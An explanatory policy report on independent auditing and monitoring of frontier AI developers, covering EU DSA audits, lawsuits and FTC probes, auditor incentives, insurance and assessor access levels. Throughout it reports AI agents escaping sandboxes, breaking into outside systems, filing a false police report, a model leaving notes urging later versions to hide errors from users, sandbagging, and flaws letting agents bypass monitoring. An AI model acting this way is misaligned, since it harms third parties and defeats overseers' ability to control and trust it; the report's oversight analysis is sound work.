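The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) provides for a routine annual audit and a special audit after a violation. Under Article 37, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless it is fully positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable for them.

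The company then has a month to adopt an "audit implementation report." For each recommendation, it must set out how it will comply, or explain why it will not and what it has done instead. It sends this report and the auditor's report to regulators and publishes both, with confidential material removed, within three months of receiving the audit.

Illinois could adopt this rule for AI with little added burden. If an auditor recommended testing a sandbox with more capable agents, the developer could still refuse, but it would have to give its reasons in writing. Regulators could challenge those reasons, and the next auditor could check whether later events had supported them.

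Most of the first audit reports came out in November 2024. Large accounting firms did much of the work, though X hired the consulting firm FTI, and the foundation behind Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, which specializes in auditing algorithms. The auditors generally found that platforms met most individual obligations. But a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so many platforms failed overall. A platform can fail over a minor reporting rule or over its handling of serious risks to the public, so the overall grade is not very informative.

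The reports were less informative on the most disputed questions. Some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on obligations that the European Commission was already investigating. In *Shortcomings of the First DSA Audits* (2025), Daniel Holznagel, a German judge who studies platform regulation, criticized auditors for this and for readily accepting platforms' own readings of the law. The Commission's audit rules make the second problem more likely because they require each platform to give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. PwC's assessments of Facebook had a similar weakness.

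Article 75 is stricter than Article 37 because the Commission decides whether the company's remedy is sufficient, whereas a company can reject the auditor's recommendation in an Article 37 audit. It applies when the Commission finds that a company has violated the special duties the DSA imposes on the largest platforms. The company must submit an action plan that includes an independent audit of whether it carried out the plan's other measures. The plan must name the auditor and describe the audit's method, timing and follow-up. A board of national regulators has a month to comment, and the Commission then has another month to decide whether the measures are sufficient. The Commission also receives the auditor's report and continues to monitor the company.

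The Commission's first decision of this kind, in December 2025, fined X €120 million. It gave X 90 working days to submit an action plan for its advertising archive and for researchers' access to public data. The fine also covered X's misleading blue checkmarks, but the rule it broke with them is not among the special duties, so X only had to tell the Commission within 60 working days what it would do about them, and no Article 75 audit would follow.

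Even if everyone met the deadlines, the auditor could not start checking the repair until about two and a half years after the case opened. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint experts to evaluate a model but has no counterpart to Article 75.

### What California could win from OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI could produce an order like these. The state wants abatement, an injunction, the return of any money or property OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, and the profits from the alleged misconduct, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The $2,500 penalty per violation would apply to each defendant separately, so the two named defendants would owe a total of about $400,000 if the court counted each of the roughly 80 losses of control as one violation. The court might instead count every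 customer whom OpenAI misled, which would produce a far larger sum. Otherwise, the injunction will matter much more than the penalties.

No court has ruled on the claims yet. If Bonta wins, the Unfair Competition Law allows the judge to issue any orders necessary to prevent further violations, including appointing a receiver, who takes control of property or a business. A judge who can appoint a receiver could probably also appoint a monitor, who would have less power, although OpenAI could appeal.

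A settlement is a more likely route to a monitor. In August, Bonta and a bipartisan coalition of attorneys general announced a proposed settlement with Meta, worth up to $17 billion, over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. Meta would have to hire an independent auditor, though the settlement was still subject to court approval, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

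The auditor's powers correct several weaknesses in Facebook's 2012 order. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the auditor would have access to relevant data, systems, records and staff, and that the public would receive summaries of the findings. The auditor would report to a committee of attorneys general, and NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that the auditor could communicate with them directly. The Wisconsin Department of Justice announced that the auditor and the committee would regularly assess the "implementation and efficacy" of the changes. The courts would keep the authority to enforce the settlement.

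Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, reports that Meta whistleblowers and others consider the auditor key to the settlement, though none of them thinks the provision is perfect. New Mexico, which won a court order in its own case against Meta that month, did not get comparable terms. A negotiated settlement can therefore give a state more verification than a win in court, perhaps because a company will accept an auditor in exchange for certainty about the other terms.

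Meta's auditor can see only material that is not legally privileged. Under a similar limit, OpenAI might argue that its analysis of an escape is privileged if its lawyers directed the investigation. A monitor would then have to reconstruct the causes from logs and interviews.

In November, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, also asked the California courts for an injunction, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the law Bonta is using. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police, among other incidents. This suit avoids OpenAI's objection that California has singled it out. But private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property, which the Attorney General does not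 have to do. They also have no investigators with legal powers, so they would need a monitor even more than Bonta would to learn whether the companies had obeyed an injunction.

### What the FTC could order

The FTC is at an earlier stage and so far seeks only information. It opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer and confirmed it on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Each is more than 50 pages long and requests records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety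 failures* reports that the FTC also plans to seek testimony from top executives and, later, information from other AI companies. Most of these details come from a single unnamed source who spoke to Axios.

The legal theory resembles the one in the Facebook case. The FTC is investigating unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). If it found that a developer had misled the public about its safeguards, it could negotiate an order requiring a safety program and an outside assessor, probably for 20 years. ABC News notes that FTC investigations can result in civil penalties, but the agency usually cannot impose them for a first deceptive act unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order. That is why Facebook paid nothing in 2012 and $5 billion in 2019. A first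 order against an AI developer would therefore matter mainly because it would create duties and expose the developer to penalties for later violations.

The order would have to be specific. In 2018, a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical testing company, to adopt a "reasonably designed" data security program, because the order was too vague to enforce. An order to maintain "reasonably secure" sandboxes could fail for the same reason. A monitor also needs precise terms, because the developer gets to propose what vague ones mean.

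Political support for an order can disappear long before the order expires. In December 2025, the FTC set aside its year-old order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the Trump administration's policy of removing obstacles to AI. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson is on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership in the industry than with regulation. But he has also suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone, so the FTC's next step is hard to predict. A court-approved settlement with a state would be harder to undo, because changing it would require a judge's approval.

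### A monitor at an AI developer

OpenAI's outside assessors can already receive unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems under its November agreements, depending on what each assessment needs, ITPro reports. A court-appointed monitor might see no more than that, but OpenAI could not end the monitor's work when a contract expired, limit it to questions that interested its own researchers, or decide alone what to do about the findings. The monitor could also ask a judge for help if OpenAI withheld something. Once a court had ordered disclosure, stonewalling of the kind the California Attorney General alleges could put the company in contempt.

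A monitor could still repeat PwC's mistake. Suppose a settlement required OpenAI to "maintain a program for secure testing" and required the monitor to certify the program every two years. OpenAI would write the program, the monitor would confirm that staff followed it, and agents could escape through a route nobody had considered. A better order would forbid any unauthorized route out of a sandbox, require the monitor to look for such routes using agents as capable as the ones OpenAI was training, and require OpenAI to report every escape to the monitor within days.

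The order should also say who can restart training after an escape. OpenAI made that decision itself in July, August and October. An alternative, based on the FTC's 2023 proposal for Meta, is to let work resume only after the monitor confirms the repair in writing. This would give a private firm power over expensive training runs, so the developer would need a quick way to appeal to the judge. People harmed by an escape would also need a quick way to appeal, or they could end up in Holmcroft's position.

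## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Unlike a court-appointed monitor, an auditor whom a developer hires under the Illinois law can lose the job if the developer dislikes the reports. Illinois and California both forbid fees that depend on the findings, but auditors in both states know that a developer can still respond to a harsh report by hiring someone else next time.

This arrangement, known as auditee-pays, can make leniency profitable. Let *V* be the profit an auditor expects from keeping a client, and *q* the amount by which a strict report raises the chance of losing that client. Let *L* be what the auditor would lose if someone exposed a lenient report, and *d* the probability of exposure. An auditor who cares only about money gains from leniency when

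*q* × *V* > *d* × *L*.

Suppose an auditor's future work for a client is worth $10 million, and a strict report raises the chance of dismissal by 20 percentage points. Strictness then costs the auditor $2 million on average. If being exposed as lenient would cost $50 million but has only a 1% chance, leniency costs $500,000 on average. With AI, the chance of exposure, *d*, may be very low, because a sandbox can have a flaw for years before an agent escapes through it.

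Few auditors would make this calculation consciously. The psychologist Max Bazerman and his co-authors have argued that even honest auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

AI evaluators already feel the pressure. Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's auditor registry law, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." The remark suggests that companies often reward evaluators with access as well as money. METR has acknowledged receiving non-public access and computing credits from AI companies, which an evaluator can lose even if it charges no fee.

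### Rating agencies and Jensen Farms

The best-known failure of having auditees pay their auditors was in finance. Before 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. Scholl explains in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an analyst thought a bundle did not deserve the top grade, AAA, the bank could take it to a more lenient agency. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crash for the US government, found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

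That figure doesn't prove that the fees were to blame, since the agencies also relied on models that badly underestimated how far house prices could fall. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarizes two studies that come closer to proving it. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. Strobl and Xia compared the grades that two agencies gave the same companies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their grades was wider where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake, which is hard to explain as honest error.

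In 2010, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, to look for an alternative to letting issuers choose their rating agencies. A plan for an independent body to assign agencies to issuers stalled, partly because nobody could agree on a good way to measure the agencies' performance. Issuers still pay whichever agency gives them the ratings they like best, according to GlobalCapital's *SEC fine no panacea for ratings risk*.

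Food safety offers a more ambiguous case. In 2011, cantaloupes from Jensen Farms in Colorado caused a listeria outbreak that infected at least 147 people and killed 33 of them. On July 25, less than a week before the first known victim fell ill, a private auditor gave the farm's packing plant 96 points out of 100 and a rating of "superior." The farm had paid for the audit. The auditor noted that the farm washed its melons in water without disinfectant, but took off no points for it. When FDA officials inspected the plant in September, they found pools of water on the floor and equipment that was hard to clean.

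The auditor's wish for repeat business may have influenced the score, but the checklist also allowed the farm to skip the disinfectant. An auditor chosen by the state might well have given a similar score using the same checklist, because changing who pays the auditor does not fix criteria that miss the danger.

### The Gujarat experiment

Isolating the effect of the payment arrangement requires changing it for some companies and not for others. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan did this with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

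Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat had been required to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that an honest one would cost a typical textile plant around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely read them. The industry sued to abolish the audits because the regulator never acted on them, but it lost.

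The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a reformed system that ran through 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 carried on as before. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
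- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

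Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the old system without warning their auditors, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual conditions at the plants.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors placed just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
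| Dust readings that backcheckers found in that range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors often reported readings just under the limit, presumably because such readings attracted little attention. They reported that 93% of plants met the limit for dust from boiler chimneys, while the backcheckers found that 59% exceeded it. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. Over the two years, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when it worked under the reformed system. The difference was therefore not simply due to better auditors moving to that system.

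About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in wastewater, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap. It shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the most extreme readings, though they argue that those readings were genuine.

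The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the cleanup was concentrated at the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to lose from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant just over the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the utilities less than 10% of the time. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so over 70% of the time.

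### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced the parts together because they had too few plants to test each part separately, and because they doubted that some would work alone. A plant that can still choose its auditor can pick a lenient one, even if the fee comes from a central pool. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers. In the formula, random assignment and a fixed fee reduce *q*, and backchecks raise *d*.

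There is some evidence about the effects of individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution had been falling under the reformed system as plants cleaned up, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. That suggests the bonus made auditors more honest, but all of them became eligible for it at the same time, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the jump. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors under the old system reported more accurately after a backcheck at one of their plants.

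The extra money alone probably did not make firms more honest. Firms that worked under both systems had the extra income either way, and they were still less honest where nobody was checking.

### A market with a handful of clients

An AI regulator could copy all four parts, but some would work less well with so few companies. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms. There are a handful of large frontier developers and few auditors. Connecticut's new pilot program, for example, will approve at most five IVOs. An auditor with five clients of equal size loses a fifth of its revenue if one leaves. Random assignment is also less random when conflicts of interest rule out most auditors, as OpenAI's contracts with four research organizations might.

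Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that recent American experience shows this is not enough. They also think assignments longer than a year may suit complex clients, since a new auditor needs time to learn the client's books. An AI auditor has to learn computing clusters, monitoring tools and internal approval rules, so assignments of two or three years would be sensible.

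Backchecking an AI audit is harder than backchecking a pollution audit. In Gujarat, the backcheckers measured the same pollutant at the same pipe soon after the auditor had. An AI developer may change its model or its sandbox after the audit, so it would have to keep a copy of each, along with the logs the auditor used. A second team could then rerun the escape tests or draw its own sample of alerts. A judgment that a company's safety culture is sound would be harder to check, because two competent auditors might honestly disagree.

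A regulator could also test auditors by planting faults for them to find. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by the economist David Rahman, in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something at random to see whether the monitor reports it. For AI, officials could arrange with a few senior engineers to disable an alarm in a test cluster, then see whether the auditor noticed. This would measure the auditor's vigilance directly, even in years when no AI agent escaped.

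The plants' response is the result least certain to apply to AI developers. The plants cut pollution because the regulator could close them and often acted against the worst polluters. Where a developer is allowed to ignore its auditor, as in Illinois, better ways of choosing and paying auditors would tell the public more about the developer but might not change what it does.

### Competing on speed and cost

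The main American proposals would still let developers choose their auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill from July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed independent verification organizations. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) points out that developers would typically select and pay the organizations that certify them.

Scholl, a policy analyst, argues that competition will push such IVOs toward speed and low cost. Once an IVO meets the government's minimum rules, "anything else is bad business," because further rigor makes it slower and more expensive than its rivals. The threat of punishment does little to change this, because punishment comes late and is often small. The accountants who audited FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, faced a fine of $745,000. Clients did abandon Arthur Andersen, the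 auditor of the energy company Enron, but Scholl says governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few.

Scholl also doubts that customers will demand strict checks. People who buy a building want it to meet the fire code because they would suffer in a fire. But much of the risk from an AI service falls on people other than the customer, so the customer may see a lightly checked developer as one that concentrates on useful features. Scholl was responding to Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, who had argued that independent verification could separate technical facts from political choices.

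Freedman and Gillian Hadfield argue for such a market in an August essay, *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026). They compare IVOs with the current arrangement, in which developers evaluate their own safety and decide which failures to disclose. They point out that Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins at three outside companies only months later, when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement. They expect a market to draw engineers and security researchers into a profession outside the labs. They do not discuss who would choose or pay the verifier, so they do not answer Scholl's main objection.

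Hadfield and Clark come closer to an answer in *Regulatory Markets*. The government would audit the private regulators, for instance by running test attacks on the systems they oversee, and could suspend or revoke the licenses of those that didn't meet its standards. It might also limit each regulator's market share so that companies could always switch to another. The threat of losing a license is meant to keep the regulators competing on cost rather than leniency.

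Weil doubts that the government could tell which licenses to revoke. He argues that a public body with enough expertise and independence to police the verifiers could do much of the verifying itself. But the Gujarat results suggest he overstates the difficulty, because checking one reading in five, combined with the other reforms, was enough to eliminate most of the false reports. A government team too small to audit every developer might still be able to repeat a few tests a year, though it would need as much expertise as the auditors.

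The plan's reliance on easy switching is a bigger weakness. Hadfield and Clark want companies to be able to change regulators easily because this keeps prices down and makes it practical to revoke a license. But it also lets a developer leave a strict regulator for a lenient one, at least until the government notices the difference. Scholl has the better argument on this point. Freedman and Hadfield are right that a check by an honest outsider is better than none, but if the developer can replace the outsider at will, a clean report may reassure the public more than it should.

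### Assignment, pools and levies

An auditor assigned by the state has no client to please, at least in that engagement. Scholl objects that random assignment removes the competition that is supposed to improve the science of measuring AI safety. If every IVO gets the same share of the work, none has a reason to invent a better test. In the second year in Gujarat, however, the researchers assigned auditors at random and still rewarded the more accurate ones. An AI regulator could similarly give auditors who did well in backchecks a greater chance of selection or higher pay. It would first need an agreed measure of quality, which the planners in the ratings market failed to find.

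Even when officials assign the auditor, some people still have an interest in a lenient finding. An auditor may hope for consulting work from the developer, and its staff may hope for jobs there, so the rules would have to ban the consulting and require a waiting period before staff could take those jobs. The officials may also prefer a lenient auditor if their governor wants the industry to stay in the state. Publishing the selection method and drawing names at random from a public list would make it harder for them to favor one.

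Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, wants companies and governments to contribute to a fund that pays evaluators, instead of having developers pay them directly. Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio. But if the developer still selects the evaluator, the evaluator still gains from being lenient. If contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes the results can also stop contributing. Because there are so few developers, losing one could greatly reduce the fund's budget.

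A compulsory levy would fix that. The NRC already recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, and a nuclear plant must pay them even if it objects to its inspectors. For AI, Trout (2024) has proposed a fee on each training run above a certain size, based mainly on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The fee would pay for a government insurance program rather than audits, but a state could fund auditors in the same way. The amount should not depend on the auditor's findings, because a developer that paid less after a lenient finding would have more reason to press for one. Developers could still lobby legislators to cut the levy for everyone, which would reduce funding for strict and lenient auditors alike.

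### Rotation and philanthropy

If the law makes a developer change auditors every few years, an auditor in its final year has no contract renewal to protect. It also knows that a successor will soon examine the same systems and may find what it missed. When Congress was considering its 2002 accounting reforms, three former SEC chairmen testified in favor of compulsory rotation for company auditors, but Congress left the requirement out.

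Rotating auditors might help alongside other reforms, but it is weak by itself. Gujarat's old system already limited auditors to three years at a plant, and almost a third of the readings were still false reports of compliance. An auditor who had to leave one plant could use a reputation for leniency to win the next. With only four or five AI auditors, each would also expect to take over clients from the others and later hand some back, so exposing a predecessor's mistakes would be awkward. Rotation also discards what an auditor has learned about the developer.

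Philanthropists can pay for checks that no company or government has ordered. An auditor with a grant does not need the developer's money, although it still needs the developer to give it access. Donors have their own interests, however. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation has funded much of the work on AI safety, was an early investor in Anthropic. A donor who is worried about AI may instead reward alarming findings, which would bias an auditor toward finding fault. Grants suit research and spot checks, but few foundations would want to pay for compulsory annual audits of some of the world's richest companies.

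### Making the insurer pay for mistakes

Weil proposes raising *L*, the loss from a wrong assessment, instead. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and the insurer would assess their safety, using its own specialists or an independent firm. An insurer would have to pay the claims if it cleared an unsafe developer, and would charge too much and lose the customer if it exaggerated the danger.

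Weil's example is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894 because faulty wiring was costing them money. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but he thinks the arrangement still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt. AI lacks this protection because it can also hurt people who did not buy it. Hugging Face, for instance, was neither OpenAI's customer in the test nor a party to it.

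Insurance is also better suited than a yearly audit to getting problems fixed. The insurer is exposed to losses for as long as the policy runs, so it has a reason to keep monitoring the developer, and it can refuse to continue coverage until the developer makes a repair. The Institute for Law & AI adds that an insurer may invest in safety where its customers would not. A company that insures every house on a street benefits when fireproofing one house protects its neighbors, a benefit the homeowner ignores. An insurer with several AI developers as customers might pay for research on sandboxes that all of them could use.

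Many insurers currently want less exposure to AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes the retreat to insurers' inability to see whether customers have the controls they claim. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such claims.

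Proposals differ on whether independent verification or insurance should come first. Freedman and Hadfield expect independent verification to make AI insurance possible by giving insurers an assessment they can trust. Weil wants to require insurance now and let insurers build the verification they need, as they did for boilers. He notes that they covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before either had a history of losses. But a legal requirement doesn't oblige any insurer to offer a policy, so a state that followed his plan might have to provide coverage itself at first.

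Insurance fails for the largest risks, as Weil acknowledges. Suppose a developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage, and its policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $50 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million of it, so it has little reason to charge for the other 98% or to look very hard for the fault that might cause the damage. Weil's remedies include making insurers publish their risk assessments, holding them liable for false ones, and keeping public oversight of catastrophic risks.

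He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes. The Price-Anderson Act can already require each owner of an American nuclear reactor to contribute after an accident at someone else's plant. A similar rule for AI would give Anthropic and Google a financial interest in whether OpenAI's auditor was any good.

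## What outside assessors may see and publish

An auditor whose fee is secure can still reach the wrong conclusion if the developer decides what it sees. Until recently, developers settled the terms of access in contracts that the public rarely saw. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company for weeks or months. The two companies offered different access, and each kept some control over what the public may read.

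### What each kind of access can show

Public documents can show an assessor which repairs a developer claims to have made to a leaking sandbox, and whether those claims are consistent, but not whether the repairs exist. Brundage and colleagues warn that public information also rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or reveals whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Confidential documents contain more detail but have a similar limit. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, acknowledges that documentation describes a system's intended design, so it offers little insight into how the system performs under stress.

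An assessor that can send queries to the model can find out some of what it can do. If the model writes working attack code, that proves it has the ability, but a failure is weaker evidence because the assessor may not have found the right prompt. Testing with the safety filters turned off shows what could happen if they failed. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the outside tests included its capacity for long autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*.

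An assessor with access to a model's internals can look for signs of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, and can retrain a copy to see whether a hidden ability emerges. Training records help explain why a model behaves as it does. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has disclosed that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised later versions to hide errors and unsafe behavior from users. An assessor who could only query the finished model might never have learned of the notes. One with the training records could also check whether OpenAI's training had rewarded the model for writing them.

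But the sandbox is separate from the model, so the assessor needs access to the company's systems, including code, server settings and alerts, to find out whether it works. METR and Redwood Research had some of this access in their pilot review at OpenAI, which ran from July 21 to August 11. Each sent one researcher, who could consult internal code, documentation and some technical staff. Besides the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, they found a potential way for the company's Codex agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They probably would not have found that flaw by querying a model.

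Internal messages show what employees knew and when. After the June 27 alert, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the run. Their messages from that day would be better evidence of their reasons than a report written after the breach.

Private interviews help an assessor decide where to look. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that employees "help you find your blind spots." The interviews must be private because few engineers will criticize a manager who is in the room. An employee may be mistaken or hold a grudge, so the assessor still needs a log or an email to confirm the story.

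This access isn't enough unless the assessor knows which systems exist. A developer runs many models at once, including internal versions with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than its public product. Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of auditing only the most visible or best-behaved system "portfolio blindness." Records of how the company uses its computing power can help prevent it, since a large training run is hard to hide if those records are accurate.

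### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence readers should place in an audit. An auditor needs more time and access to reach each successive level.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; written statements from the company; interviews with key staff | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
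| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months, at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training logs; records of incidents, decisions and computing use; interviews across several departments | Problems in areas it did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | The internals of all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Collusion, or deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
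| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all computing hardware; short-notice inspections; full access for several separately chosen audit teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of what the company says at face value and can report only that it found no glaring problems. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathered itself, for example by repeating a sample of the company's tests or comparing the statistical signature of the model it examined with that of the model in use. This can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but the auditor still assumes the company is not actively deceiving it.

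An AAL-3 conclusion is highly likely to be true, though Brundage and colleagues think a very skeptical party would still not rely on it when the stakes were very high. Someone other than the developer must pay for an AAL-3 audit. AAL-4 is meant to be reliable even when a rich and determined party tries to cheat. It borrows from arms control and could be used to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

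Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 could possibly follow by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. Frontier developers can easily afford these sums, so access and skilled staff are probably harder to obtain than money.

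An AAL-1 audit of the sandbox repair would add little to the developer's own account. An AAL-2 audit could support closure if the auditor's sample included the sandbox. A regulator that suspected the developer of hiding a second, leakier sandbox would need an AAL-3 audit.

### The pledges of September 2026

Outside assessors of AI models had very few rights at first. METR has written that its work on GPT-4 and on Claude, an early Anthropic model, should not be considered an audit. It did that work under nondisclosure agreements that gave it no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.

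On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let METR and other outsiders check whether Anthropic keeps its safety promises and judge the alignment of its models, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Under his plan, they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the same day by pledging to give independent evaluators "employee-like access." Days later, OpenAI said they should also have "editorial independence."

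The White House Accord, which both companies signed at the end of the month and President Trump has called "morally binding," is much vaguer. The one-page document lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that it does not say how evaluators should carry out the reviews. A developer could arguably satisfy it with a few weeks of queries to a single model. In a public letter that month, evaluators set out stricter minimum conditions, including control over their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

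The companies' private positions were more restrictive than their public ones, at least at first. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports and said its standard practice was to redact confidential information. One of the two people said Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators by October 8.

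### What Anthropic put in place

On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the company withheld customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the internal design of its models). UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that the company encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

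Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the deleted material. These terms are close to what Amodei promised.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR is so far the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will get less access than METR but similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started in this tier with a review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Updates* shows that METR has published reviews of two other parts of that report, on misalignment and on AI that automates research.

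Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic says evaluators need suitable expertise and independence, and should not, for example, hold shares in the developer or receive funding from it. But Anthropic decides who qualifies and which tier they enter. New evaluators therefore have a reason to avoid offending the company until they reach a tier where they can publish freely.

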